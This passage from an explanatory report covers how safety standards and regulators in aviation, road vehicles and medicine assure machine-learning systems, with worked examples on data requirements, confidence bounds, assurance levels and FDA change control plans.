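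The clearest gaps are in the data and training stages. A supplier can describe its training data in general terms, but the station cannot establish whether the data contains enough correct isolation procedures or many bad ones. This also weakens verification, because if the station takes test cases from a published manual, the model may have been trained on the answers, and the test would then measure recall. Unpublished drawings of the station's own pipes make a better test.

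Agents need further evidence of safety because they can take a dangerous step and still give a correct final answer. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measures that cover the whole sequence of actions, including how often an agent takes an unsafe action, whether it waits for confirmation before important steps, and whether a person can interrupt it. These measures could contribute to a functional safety analysis, but the framework is not a functional safety standard, and the rate of unsafe actions depends on which tasks the testers choose.

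The York researchers' later guidance on autonomous systems in complex environments, SACE (2022), places the learned model within a safety case for the whole system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, covers general-purpose models as well as narrow ones and combines technical safety with ethical and social questions. The station can use this broader structure to address suppliers, supervisors and misuse, but it would still lack the records of how the model was trained.

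The station can make its case depend less on those records. If conventional software checks every draft against the piping drawing, the claim that no draft omits a valve depends on that software and on an accurate drawing. Engineers can develop the software under the ordinary requirements of IEC 61508, and technicians can compare the drawing with the pipes. The language model could change without affecting this part of the argument. Claims that the software cannot check, such as whether the oil pump must keep running until the shaft cools, would still depend on the supervisor.

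## Aircraft and road vehicles: how assurance rules treat each method

The maker of an aircraft or a car needs most of the safety evidence before the first trip, because an aircraft on approach or a car in traffic cannot wait while someone checks a doubtful output. The compressor station's supervisor has that time, and can leave the machine off until someone has traced the pipes if a draft isolation procedure looks doubtful. Aviation and road-vehicle rules both begin with how badly a failure could hurt people. European aviation guidance keeps learned models out of the most critical functions for now, but the main road-vehicle standards set no such limit.

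### How aviation scales effort with criticality

Aviation gives each function a design assurance level (DAL), from A to E, according to the worst effect its failure could have. The level determines how many objectives the software must meet under DO-178C, the international standard for airborne software.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Allowed rate per flight hour | DO-178C objectives | Failure-free service needed to show the rate |
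|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 10,000 years |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 100 years |
| C | Major, with much more work for the crew and possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 1 year |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 26 | 4 days |
| E | None | No limit | 0 | – |

(The last column applies the rule of three to an illustrative fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.)

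At levels A to C, the objectives include structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run. Level C requires the tests to run every statement. Level B also requires them to produce both outcomes of every decision, and level A adds proof that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If no test has run a piece of code, that code may serve no requirement, or the tests may not cover one of the requirements.

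This check does not work for a neural network because the network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. An assessor could not learn from that figure how the network handles a sign half covered by snow.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

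Learning assurance is aviation's term for the evidence that fills this gap. EASA defines it as planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model must perform as specified, generalise to new inputs and tolerate disturbances.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down one side from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then up the other side, testing each part and then the whole. EASA adds a second V for data and training, making a W. The camera that Pai analysed, which warns pilots of "no entry" signs during taxiing, illustrates each stage.

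The safety assessment comes first and changes little. It allows two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations, from which Pai derived a limit of 10% missed images. The team then describes the operational design domain, meaning the airports, sign designs, distances, taxi speeds, light and weather that the camera must handle. This description partly compensates for the lack of a link between requirement and code. Engineers can use it to check whether the system was meant to handle the conditions in which it produced an output, even though they cannot identify the rule that produced it.

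Next, the team sets requirements for the data, such as completeness and correct labels, and checks the images against them. As in AMLAS, it keeps separate sets for training, development and final testing, and it puts all pictures of one physical sign in the same set. The team also records how it produced each version of the model, so an investigator can trace a fault to the data or a training choice.

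EASA then expects a numerical bound on how much worse the model could perform on new images. An independent test set can supply one. If the detector misses 8.8% of Pai's 26,393 independent images, its true miss rate is no more than 10%, with 99.9% confidence. Bounds calculated from the training images are much weaker, because training picks the model that happens to fit those images. One standard bound allows for every model that training could have picked. With *N* possible models, *n* independent images and an accepted chance *δ* of being wrong:

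true error ≤ training error + √[(ln *N* + ln(1/*δ*)) / (2*n*)]

A small network with a million weights of eight bits each has 2 to the power of eight million possible settings, so reducing the last term of the bound to 1.2 percentage points would take about 19 billion images. Researchers have found tighter bounds, but a test on unused data still needs far fewer images.

At the middle of the W, the team freezes the model and converts it for the aircraft's processor, which may store each weight with fewer digits. Suppose the conversion raises the miss rate per image from 10% to an illustrative 13%. Under Pai's rule, the model must detect the sign in at least six of 12 images. If misses are independent between images, missed signs rise from about 0.5 to 2.7 per 10,000 taxi operations, which exceeds the limit of two. EASA therefore expects developers to document every conversion and show that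 the model still performs as it did before. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, separate tests of the software and hardware items cannot show this, so engineers have to compare the installed model with the trained one in the integrated system.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not specify tools or processes for meeting its objectives, and that how to meet them remains an open question. Two manufacturers could therefore submit quite different evidence for the same claim about a sign detector.

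### AI levels

EASA also grades systems by how they share decisions with people, using four levels, three of which have two sublevels each. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to taxiing.

| AI level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI analyses data without a direct user or a link to decisions | Sorts recorded images of signs after a flight |
| 1A | The AI helps a person perceive | Highlights a sign on the pilot's display |
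| 1B | The AI helps a person choose | Recommends stopping |
| 2A | The AI acts towards the person's goal, and the person can override it | Brakes at a sign while the pilot supervises |
| 2B | The AI and the person pursue a shared goal together | Agrees changes to the taxi route with the pilot |
| 3A | The AI decides, and a person steps in when alerted | Taxis an uncrewed aircraft under remote supervision |
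| 3B | The AI decides with no person involved | Taxis an uncrewed aircraft alone |

These are near-term prospects. *EASA Addresses Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Updated Concept Paper* (AIN, 2024) describes visual guidance that is close to the low end of the scale, and Boeing has presented EASA with its investigation of an AI-based system that taxis an aircraft automatically.

The DAL depends on how severe a failure would be, but the AI level does not. A display that highlights airport signs is at level 1A in both sunshine and dense fog. In sunshine the pilot will probably see a sign that the camera misses, so the failure is minor. In fog the pilot may depend on the display, and the same miss could put the aircraft on a runway in the path of another aircraft. A manufacturer that wants to sell the display for use in fog therefore needs a new safety assessment, even if the model stays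 the same.

That assessment could rule the model out. The 2024 version of EASA's guidance, Issue 02 of its AI concept paper, initially accepts no learned models at DAL A or B, and it covers only supervised learning done before installation. Placing the model inside a larger conventional system does not by itself justify a lower DAL.

### Proposed rules and exploratory guidance

EASA has since published two further documents with different legal weight. The first, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025 and proposes detailed specifications that would turn the AI Act's requirements into aviation rules. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the notice covers AI levels 1 and 2 and data-driven AI, here meaning supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this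 rulemaking, bases the work on Issue 02.

The public comment period closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not answered the comments, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular fields, such as aircraft certification and air traffic management. Until EASA completes these steps, it handles individual applications through special conditions.

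The other document, Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, appeared on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) says it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which draws conclusions from explicitly stored facts and rules) and level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent. Issue 03 explores possible requirements and is not binding, so a manufacturer that trains a taxiing controller by reinforcement learning can use it to prepare but cannot rely on it to gain approval.

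### Language models and the safety credit in Issue 03

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the draft's opening chapters, reports that Issue 03 explicitly includes generative language models and provides a way to use off-the-shelf models, subject to strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of their performance. This is a significant change because learning assurance, like AMLAS, depends on control of the data and the training, which the buyer of a language model lacks. Assurance must then depend mostly on evaluation of the finished model, which is reasonable only where an error does little harm or someone will catch it.

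The limits on criticality therefore matter more than the inclusion of language models. A language model that helps an engineer search maintenance manuals could fall within those limits. One that tells a crew which engine to shut down would have to meet much stricter requirements, because a mistake could lead the crew to shut down the working engine.

Issue 03 also proposes a credit for "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails, but not the accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than its failures would otherwise require. The credit would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or take a system below a fixed floor, and an EASA board would judge each case.

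Suppose ten aircraft per million flights pass a "no entry" sign. A camera prevents eight of these errors but causes one new one, perhaps by distracting the pilot, so the total falls to three. A conventional assessment mainly covers the error the camera causes. Giving credit for the errors it prevents could justify a less rigorous assurance level, but if that level let through a defect that caused eight new errors instead of one, the benefit would vanish. The credit therefore depends on a good estimate of how much harm the omitted work would have prevented, which is hardest to estimate for a new technology.

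The credit could matter most at the boundary between levels B and C. If EASA kept learned models out of level B but let the credit move a function to level C, the credit would reduce the work required and also allow a model that the ceiling now excludes. The board would then be deciding whether the ceiling applies.

The draft also suggests gathering evidence through "shadow operations", in which a system runs in service without controlling anything, much like the silent trials of sepsis models. At level 3, it suggests, a separate oversight system could monitor the model in place of an absent operator. Such a system is a runtime monitor, so it should not depend on the model's camera.

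### The FAA and the joint industry standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with specific applications instead of general rules. It uses existing certification procedures where it can and settles new questions for each project in an agreement called an issue paper. Its first steps cover only "learned" models, which stay fixed in service, not "learning" models, which continue to change.

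In an early case, Collins Aerospace used a compact neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose a level D function because the pilot makes the decision and a bad recommendation does little harm. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could meet the airworthiness requirements. Being a small part of a larger program did not reduce the assurance required of the network.

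Europe and the United States hope to share one standard for learned models, as they already share DO-178C. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing it as ED-324/ARP6983. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) sets out the planned first issue, which covers supervised learning completed before installation and functions up to DAL C, but not information security or human factors.

The standard has not been published. Its committee was aiming for June 2026 after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027, as is supporting material showing companies how to apply the standard.

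| Document | Status in late 2026 | Methods | Role and criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance from 2024 | Mainly supervised learning | AI levels 1 and 2, initially without DAL A or B |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules | Supervised and unsupervised learning | AI levels 1 and 2 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and language models | Adds AI level 3 |
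| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | Supervised learning | Up to DAL C |

The compressor station's vibration model would fit all four documents if it monitored an aircraft engine as an advisory tool, and so would a fixed vision model. A typical language model would fall outside the first issue of ED-324, even in a harmless role, because developers usually train it first to predict text and later by reinforcement learning.

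The FAA worries that ED-324 gives too much weight to the development process and too little to the finished model. It wants applicants to specify and measure properties of the model such as expected error, confidence in each output, sensitivity to small input changes, and behaviour outside the operational design domain. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's main concern is whether the standard will be ready in time for its rulemaking.

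The FAA's emphasis on results suits the simple functions it has started with. At level D, a fleet can collect 3,000 failure-free hours in days, so results can support most of the argument, but at level A the same approach would take millennia. EASA's emphasis on process becomes more important as criticality rises, but a careful process is weak evidence until experience shows which of its steps prevent errors. A manufacturer that sells in both the US and Europe may have to produce both kinds of evidence, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicated certification could make some safety improvements too expensive.

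### Faults under ISO 26262

Road-vehicle standards instead divide the work by the cause of the harm. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure to the situation (1 to 4) and controllability, meaning how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm (1 to 3). A table in the standard converts these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), with the same result as adding them. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the highest level, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

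Suppose a car fails to detect a pedestrian on a city street. The injury could be fatal (severity 3), and people cross in front of cars on most city trips (exposure 4). If the car has no driver, the pedestrian may be unable to escape (controllability 3), so the total is 10 and the function needs ASIL D. With an attentive driver who can normally brake in time, controllability might be 2, which gives ASIL C. That lower rating is sound only if drivers watch the road, and in the BlueCruise crashes the drivers did not respond.

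A hardware fault can cause the miss. If one bit flips in the memory that holds the network's weights, a weight of 0.5 can become about 1.7 × 10³⁸ in a common number format, making the output meaningless. Engineers can add memory that corrects such errors. For ASIL D, the standard's target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. Its software requirements cover programming mistakes, such as a wrong sign in the code that converts an image position into metres.

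But the network can fail to recognise a person in dark clothes pushing a bicycle even when the camera, the memory and the code all work correctly. Reducing the hardware failure rate to zero would not prevent this error.

### Insufficient performance under ISO 21448

ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns harm from a system that works as designed but not well enough. Such a hazard arises when a triggering condition, such as low sun, exposes a weakness in the system. The weakness can be in performance, as when the detector cannot distinguish a dark coat from a dark road, or in the specification, as in the Tempe car's assumption that people cross only at crosswalks. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver looking at a phone.

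The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system is safe in them. Developers can reproduce a known dangerous scenario and then improve the detector, add another kind of sensor or stop the system from operating in that condition. Unknown dangerous scenarios are harder to reduce because nobody can list them. Developers search for them through road tests, varied simulations and field reports.

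A formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed can estimate how much of the danger is still unknown:

chance that the next event has a new cause ≈ number of causes seen exactly once / total number of events

As an illustration, if test drives produce 400 late detections, and 30 triggering conditions account for only one each, about 7.5% (30/400) of further late detections will come from conditions the team has not seen. The estimate assumes that future roads resemble the test roads, so a company cannot use it to predict what its vehicles will meet in a new country. It also ignores how severe each late detection is.

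### Data and models under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from 2024, covers what a developer should do with a training set, which ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 leave open. It requires developers to derive the AI system's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, and to specify, design, verify and maintain the data. They must also analyse where the model's outputs could be insufficient and build an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

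Suppose the car in the missed-pedestrian example travels at 50 km/h, takes half a second to confirm a detection and brakes at 7 m/s². It needs about 21 m to stop, so the vision model must first detect the pedestrian from at least that far away. The dataset specification would require examples of people walking, running, using wheelchairs and pushing bicycles, in daylight and at night, on and off crosswalks.

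Ordinary driving supplies these groups unevenly. If one pedestrian in 1,000 pushes a bicycle, a team that collects encounters at random will need about 300,000 pedestrians to get the 300 encounters that a claim of fewer than 1% missed requires. It would do better to stage many of them. (All these figures are illustrative.)

The table shows how the standards divide up the possible causes of the same missed pedestrian. Real failures often cross the boundaries.

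| Cause | Main standard | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A damaged memory cell changes a weight | ISO 26262 | Hardware failure rates and tests of error correction |
| A programming mistake misplaces the detection | ISO 26262 | Requirements, code reviews and software tests |
| Low sun hides the person from a working camera | ISO 21448 | Tests in glare, and limits on when the system operates |
| The specification omits people outside crosswalks | ISO 21448 | Analysis of scenarios and road tests |
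| The training set has few people pushing bicycles | ISO/PAS 8800 | Data requirements and results for that group |

### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires an assurance case, which it calls a safety case, for the whole vehicle, including its maintenance, its software updates and its effect on other road users. An independent assessor reviews the case. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. The standard does not prescribe a technology or set a maximum crash rate.

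A safety case might include the claim that the car detects pedestrians early enough to stop. The evidence could include the ISO 26262 hardware analysis, the ISO 21448 scenario tests and the ISO/PAS 8800 data records. The safety case also has to include an argument for how this evidence, taken together, supports the claim. For example, if the scenario tests used a camera with a newer lens than the production car's, the claim could be false even if each piece of evidence met its own standard.

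UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a safety claim is no longer true. For example, a company might set a limit of one late detection per 100,000 pedestrians. Exceeding that limit would cast doubt on the safety argument even if every car had stopped in time. Similarly, an indicator that tracked entries into closed lanes could have revealed Waymo's freeway problem before any crash.

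This flexibility lets developers choose their own claims and limits. A weak limit can make poor performance look like success, so the quality of the assessor is decisive. The committee behind the 2025 draft of ED-324 drew on both UL 4600 and AMLAS, but the draft adds aviation's cap on how critical a system can be.

### End-to-end and vision-language-action driving

Most of these methods are easiest to apply to a car with separate parts for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning a path. Engineers can set a requirement for the detector alone and test the detector on labelled images. An end-to-end model turns camera images directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. It may contain no identifiable pedestrian detector, in which case engineers can only set testable safety requirements for the whole network.

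ISO 21448 and UL 4600 still work at that scale, because their scenarios and claims concern what the vehicle does. A tester can place a dummy in front of the car and check whether the car stops. ISO/PAS 8800 can also set requirements for the output, such as a minimum distance from every person. The tests are harder to run, however, because an end-to-end model's steering changes the images it sees next. A recorded video is enough to test a detector, but testing an end-to-end model requires a simulator that generates those images realistically.

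Developers can train the network to report detected objects alongside its path. These reports help an investigator, but the path need not depend on them, so the car may brake when the network has not reported a person, or drive on when it has. A vision-language-action model's written explanation has the same limitation. Such a model is also first trained on internet data. Its makers can specify their own driving recordings under ISO/PAS 8800, but they cannot reconstruct how the earlier data affected the result.

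ISO 26262 permits engineers to divide a demanding requirement between independent parts. One option is to develop a separate emergency-braking system to ASIL D and give the end-to-end network only ordinary quality management for that hazard. The braking system would then have to detect the pedestrian itself. Radar or lidar can detect that something is in the way without classifying it, which makes conventional verification more feasible. But the braking system must also avoid stopping for signs and bridges, the problem that led Ford to restrict braking for stationary vehicles. If its designers solve this with a second neural network, the braking system will contain a network that is also difficult to verify.

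Updates put end-to-end models at a further disadvantage. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that a new model is no worse. A developer that retrains the network every month will probably never finish that test with one version. In a car with separate components, evidence about the detector stays mostly valid when only the path planner changes, whereas retraining an end-to-end network can change everything it does.

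Supporters can reply that the boundaries between separate parts also cause errors, as when the Tempe car's software ignored the woman's earlier positions whenever her label changed. A network trained as a whole could learn to keep information that a designer failed to pass on. This is a good reason to expect better driving on average, but the assessor would still have fewer ways to find out where the network drives worse.

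### Excluding a method or admitting it on evidence

Supporters of aviation's limit at DAL C can point out that testing cannot show that a system meets the strictest failure rates, so assessors have to rely on the development process. Learning assurance lacks the decades of experience behind the process for conventional software. SAE International and EUROCAE present the limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. A fixed limit is also easier to enforce than a judgement about evidence, particularly when a manufacturer has already spent years on a product.

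The first argument for admitting learned models on evidence is that a ceiling on them would exclude some for no good reason. Christensen and colleagues combined collision-avoidance networks with lists of exceptions, and the combination gives the same advice as the original table at every point in the table. If a safety assessment placed that simplified function at level B, the ceiling would forbid the network but allow a table with identical contents.

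The training method is also a poor guide to risk. Supervised learning, the category that aviation committees admitted first, can produce an end-to-end driving model that imitates recorded drivers. Such a model is much harder to verify than a five-input controller trained by reinforcement learning. Excluding a method can also lead to deaths if the older system that remains in use is less safe.

Evidence for admission would have to come from several sources. Christensen and colleagues cite a review that found that formal verification, runtime monitoring and restrictions on a system's design each meet only some certification objectives, and that no single method is enough at every level of criticality.

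A ceiling is still a sensible default for functions that could kill people, with two exceptions. A developer should be able to exceed the ceiling by checking the model over its entire set of inputs, or by showing that an independent, conventionally verified component can prevent the harm when the model fails. The collision-avoidance networks could qualify for the first exception within their simplified world. The sign camera qualifies for neither exception in fog, when the pilot cannot see the sign. An end-to-end driving model would need the second exception, which requires a separate braking system that can detect the pedestrian.

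## Medical devices and clinical decisions

In medicine, a doctor is usually the separate safeguard against a model's errors. The US Congress relied on this safeguard when it decided which medical software to regulate. If a doctor can review the reasons for a recommendation, the software that produced it may not count as a medical device.

### When decision support is a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software according to its intended use. A company can sell a language model for writing letters without the FDA's permission, but may need permission to sell the same model for diagnosing pneumonia. Companies can dispute which uses need permission. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom, a maker of glucose sensors, added a generative feature in 2024 that turns users' data into wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature needed no premarket submission.

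Congress exempted some decision support in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that exempt software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It uses medical information of the kind clinicians discuss, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
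4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a small correction on 29 January. The 2022 guidance had treated a risk score for a specific disease as a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It gives examples in which a small change would make the rules apply again.

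| Software the FDA does not intend to pursue | Similar software it still regulates |
|---|---|
| Estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Estimates the same risk for the next 24 hours |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and recommends a diagnosis | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

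An alarm for sepsis also remains a device, a description that fits the alerts of the Epic Sepsis Model.

The conditions affect the three families differently, although none refers to a type of model. Computer vision models that read medical images always fail the first condition. Predictive models fail it if they analyse a pattern. The FDA counts hourly oxygen readings as a pattern, but generally not a single blood pressure result. A language model that reads typed notes and suggests diagnoses to a doctor can meet the first three conditions most easily, though its output is the hardest to test.

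The fourth condition is a bigger obstacle for language models. The FDA recommends that companies describe the method, the data and the validation results in plain language and point out missing inputs. A company that builds on a supplier's model may not know what data the supplier used.

The FDA excludes urgent decisions from the exemption because people under time pressure are more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. The Pakistani trial with planted errors showed that people can also accept wrong suggestions when they have enough time.

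### What authorisation requires

IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries in the FDA's list of AI devices as of 4 September 2026, 76% of them in radiology. The list sorts devices by medical specialty, so the radiology share is only a rough guide to the number of vision models. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA authorised a record 331 AI devices in 2025 and that most authorised AI devices do not use generative AI.

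Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The evidence the manufacturer provides depends on the kind of output the device produces.

| | Patient-risk score | Image reader | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Whether the event happened | Experts' labels or a biopsy | Experts' judgement of each response |
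| Typical test | Records from hospitals not used in training | Stored images, sometimes read by doctors with and without the AI | No settled method |
| Useful measures | Sensitivity, false alerts, calibration | Sensitivity, false positives, location | Harmful, missing or invented statements |
| Main gap | Treatment changes the outcome | Doctors may behave differently in practice | Users can ask anything |

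The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from January 2025, covers evidence over a device's whole life. It includes an example of a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose, performance and limits. The final version is on the B-list, the lower-priority part of the FDA's guidance agenda.

Few authorised AI devices have evidence that they improve patient outcomes. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) reports a search of trial registries and publications for every AI device authorised by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. The search could have missed trials that do not name the product, and software that only measures an organ may not need an outcome trial.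 Even so, authorisation is weak evidence that a device helps patients.

### A randomised trial of mammogram reading

Researchers in Sweden collected much stronger evidence in a trial called MASAI. In 2021 and 2022, they randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

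| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Some of the 76 extra cancers might never have harmed the women, although 53 were invasive. Cancers found between screenings are a better test, because they include tumours that the radiologists missed. The rate of these cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its goal of ruling out a rise of 20% or more but did not establish a reduction.

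The results apply to one AI product in one country's screening programme. They do not support removing radiologists, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

### A change control plan, step by step

A manufacturer that retrains an authorised model may need to make a new submission, because retraining can significantly affect safety. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can have the FDA review planned changes in advance. Such a plan has three parts: the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Plans are available for all three main routes to market (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

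Suppose a score uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to predict whether a hospital patient will need intensive care within 12 hours. A plan could work as follows (the numbers are illustrative).

1. The manufacturer lists the permitted changes. Once a year it may retrain the model on newer records and move the alert threshold between 10% and 20%. The inputs, the patient group and the predicted event stay the same.
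2. It sets rules for the data. The newest six months are for testing only, and no patient appears in both training and test data. Reviewers check separately the patients whom doctors treated because of an alert.
3. It sets pass marks before it retrains anything. The model must catch at least 80% of cases, with no more than six false alerts for each true one. Predicted and observed risks must agree within two percentage points in every age group.
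4. It assesses what the changes could do, separately and together. A lower threshold might be harmless by itself but overwhelm one ward after retraining.
5. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.
6. After authorisation, the manufacturer retrains and tests the model. If the new version passes, it runs silently for a month before hospitals switch, and the old version stays available. If it fails, hospitals keep the old version.

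Adding a blood test as an input, or using the score for children, would fall outside this plan. In a clearance letter, the FDA (2025) warned that a departure from the plan requires a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Selling the changed device without that submission is illegal.

The third step needs enough cases. If the new version catches a share *s* of *n* test cases, the lower 95% limit on its true sensitivity is roughly:

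*s* − 1.645 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

If a model catches 85% of 100 cases, the lower confidence limit is 79.1%, which does not support the claim that it catches at least 80%. With 200 cases, the limit rises to 80.8%, which is enough. If 2% of patients need intensive care, collecting 200 cases would require 10,000 admissions, so a small hospital could not validate its own version every year.

A plan should also compare each version with the one the FDA first reviewed. If the plan only limited each update to a loss of one percentage point from the previous version, ten updates could all pass and together lower performance by ten points.

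### The first device with a language model

The FDA has authorised at least one device that contains a language model, UpDoc, which has the narrow role of helping adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company describes it as the first authorised medical software with patient-facing language models. The company announced the authorisation in June 2026, but Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) dates the clearance to 23 December 2025.

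Patients can report glucose readings, meals and symptoms to a language model by voice or chat, while separate software calculates the dose from rules that a clinician has set. If a patient reports a symptom that the rules do not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. This is the containment approach used in industry, in which conventional logic controls the dangerous output.

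The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* compares UpDoc with an earlier insulin calculator and does not mention language models. It lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The evidence came from software tests, a risk analysis, cybersecurity documents and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. This evidence is reasonable for a dose calculator, but it leaves open the important question of how accurate the conversation is.

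Suppose the clinician's rule adds two units of insulin when three morning readings average more than 130 mg/dL. A patient reports 118, 124 and 115, an average of 119, so the dose should stay the same. If the software hears "one fifteen" as "one fifty", the average becomes 131 and the dose rises. A limit on each increase reduces the harm, but the calculation is correct for the wrong number. Reading the values back to the patient before calculating would be a cheap safeguard. (The rule and readings are illustrative.)

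UpDoc also has a change control plan that requires the dosing logic to remain deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. The FDA's summary refers to six categories of change but lists five, including new languages and new ways to enter data. None of the five covers replacing the language model.

Other generative products are at earlier stages. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) describes a model from Cognita that drafts X-ray reports, and *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) covers a similar tool from Aidoc. A breakthrough designation gives a company more help from the FDA during development and review, but it does not authorise sales. Unpacked, a generative mental-health product from Limbic, is already on the market without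 authorisation, under an FDA pilot called TEMPO. Limbic will use patient data to support a later application, according to Innolitics.

### Testing open-ended output

At its first meeting, in 2024, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI throughout their life, not just before sale. The agency published a discussion paper on the same subject in August 2026. Its central concern, as quoted by Digital Health Insights, is that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices.

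The FDA is considering a competence assessment loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. It would combine a device's results on benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, reports that companies would test the finished device as well as the underlying model. This matters because instructions, document searches and filters can all change an answer.

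Examiners can assume that a doctor who solves hard cases will also solve easy ones, but Kelly and colleagues found that language models can fail questions most people find simple. A model's weakness can also affect every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's affects one practice. Monitoring after release therefore matters more for models than monitoring does for doctors.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice.

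### Microsoft's diagnostic study

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that their system MAI-DxO diagnosed simulated cases more accurately than generalist physicians. The system and the physicians both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for physicians.

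The second result, a gap of 33 percentage points on typical cases, matters more for ordinary care. Generalists would refer many of the journal's cases to a specialist, so a low score on those cases is weak evidence of performance in routine work.

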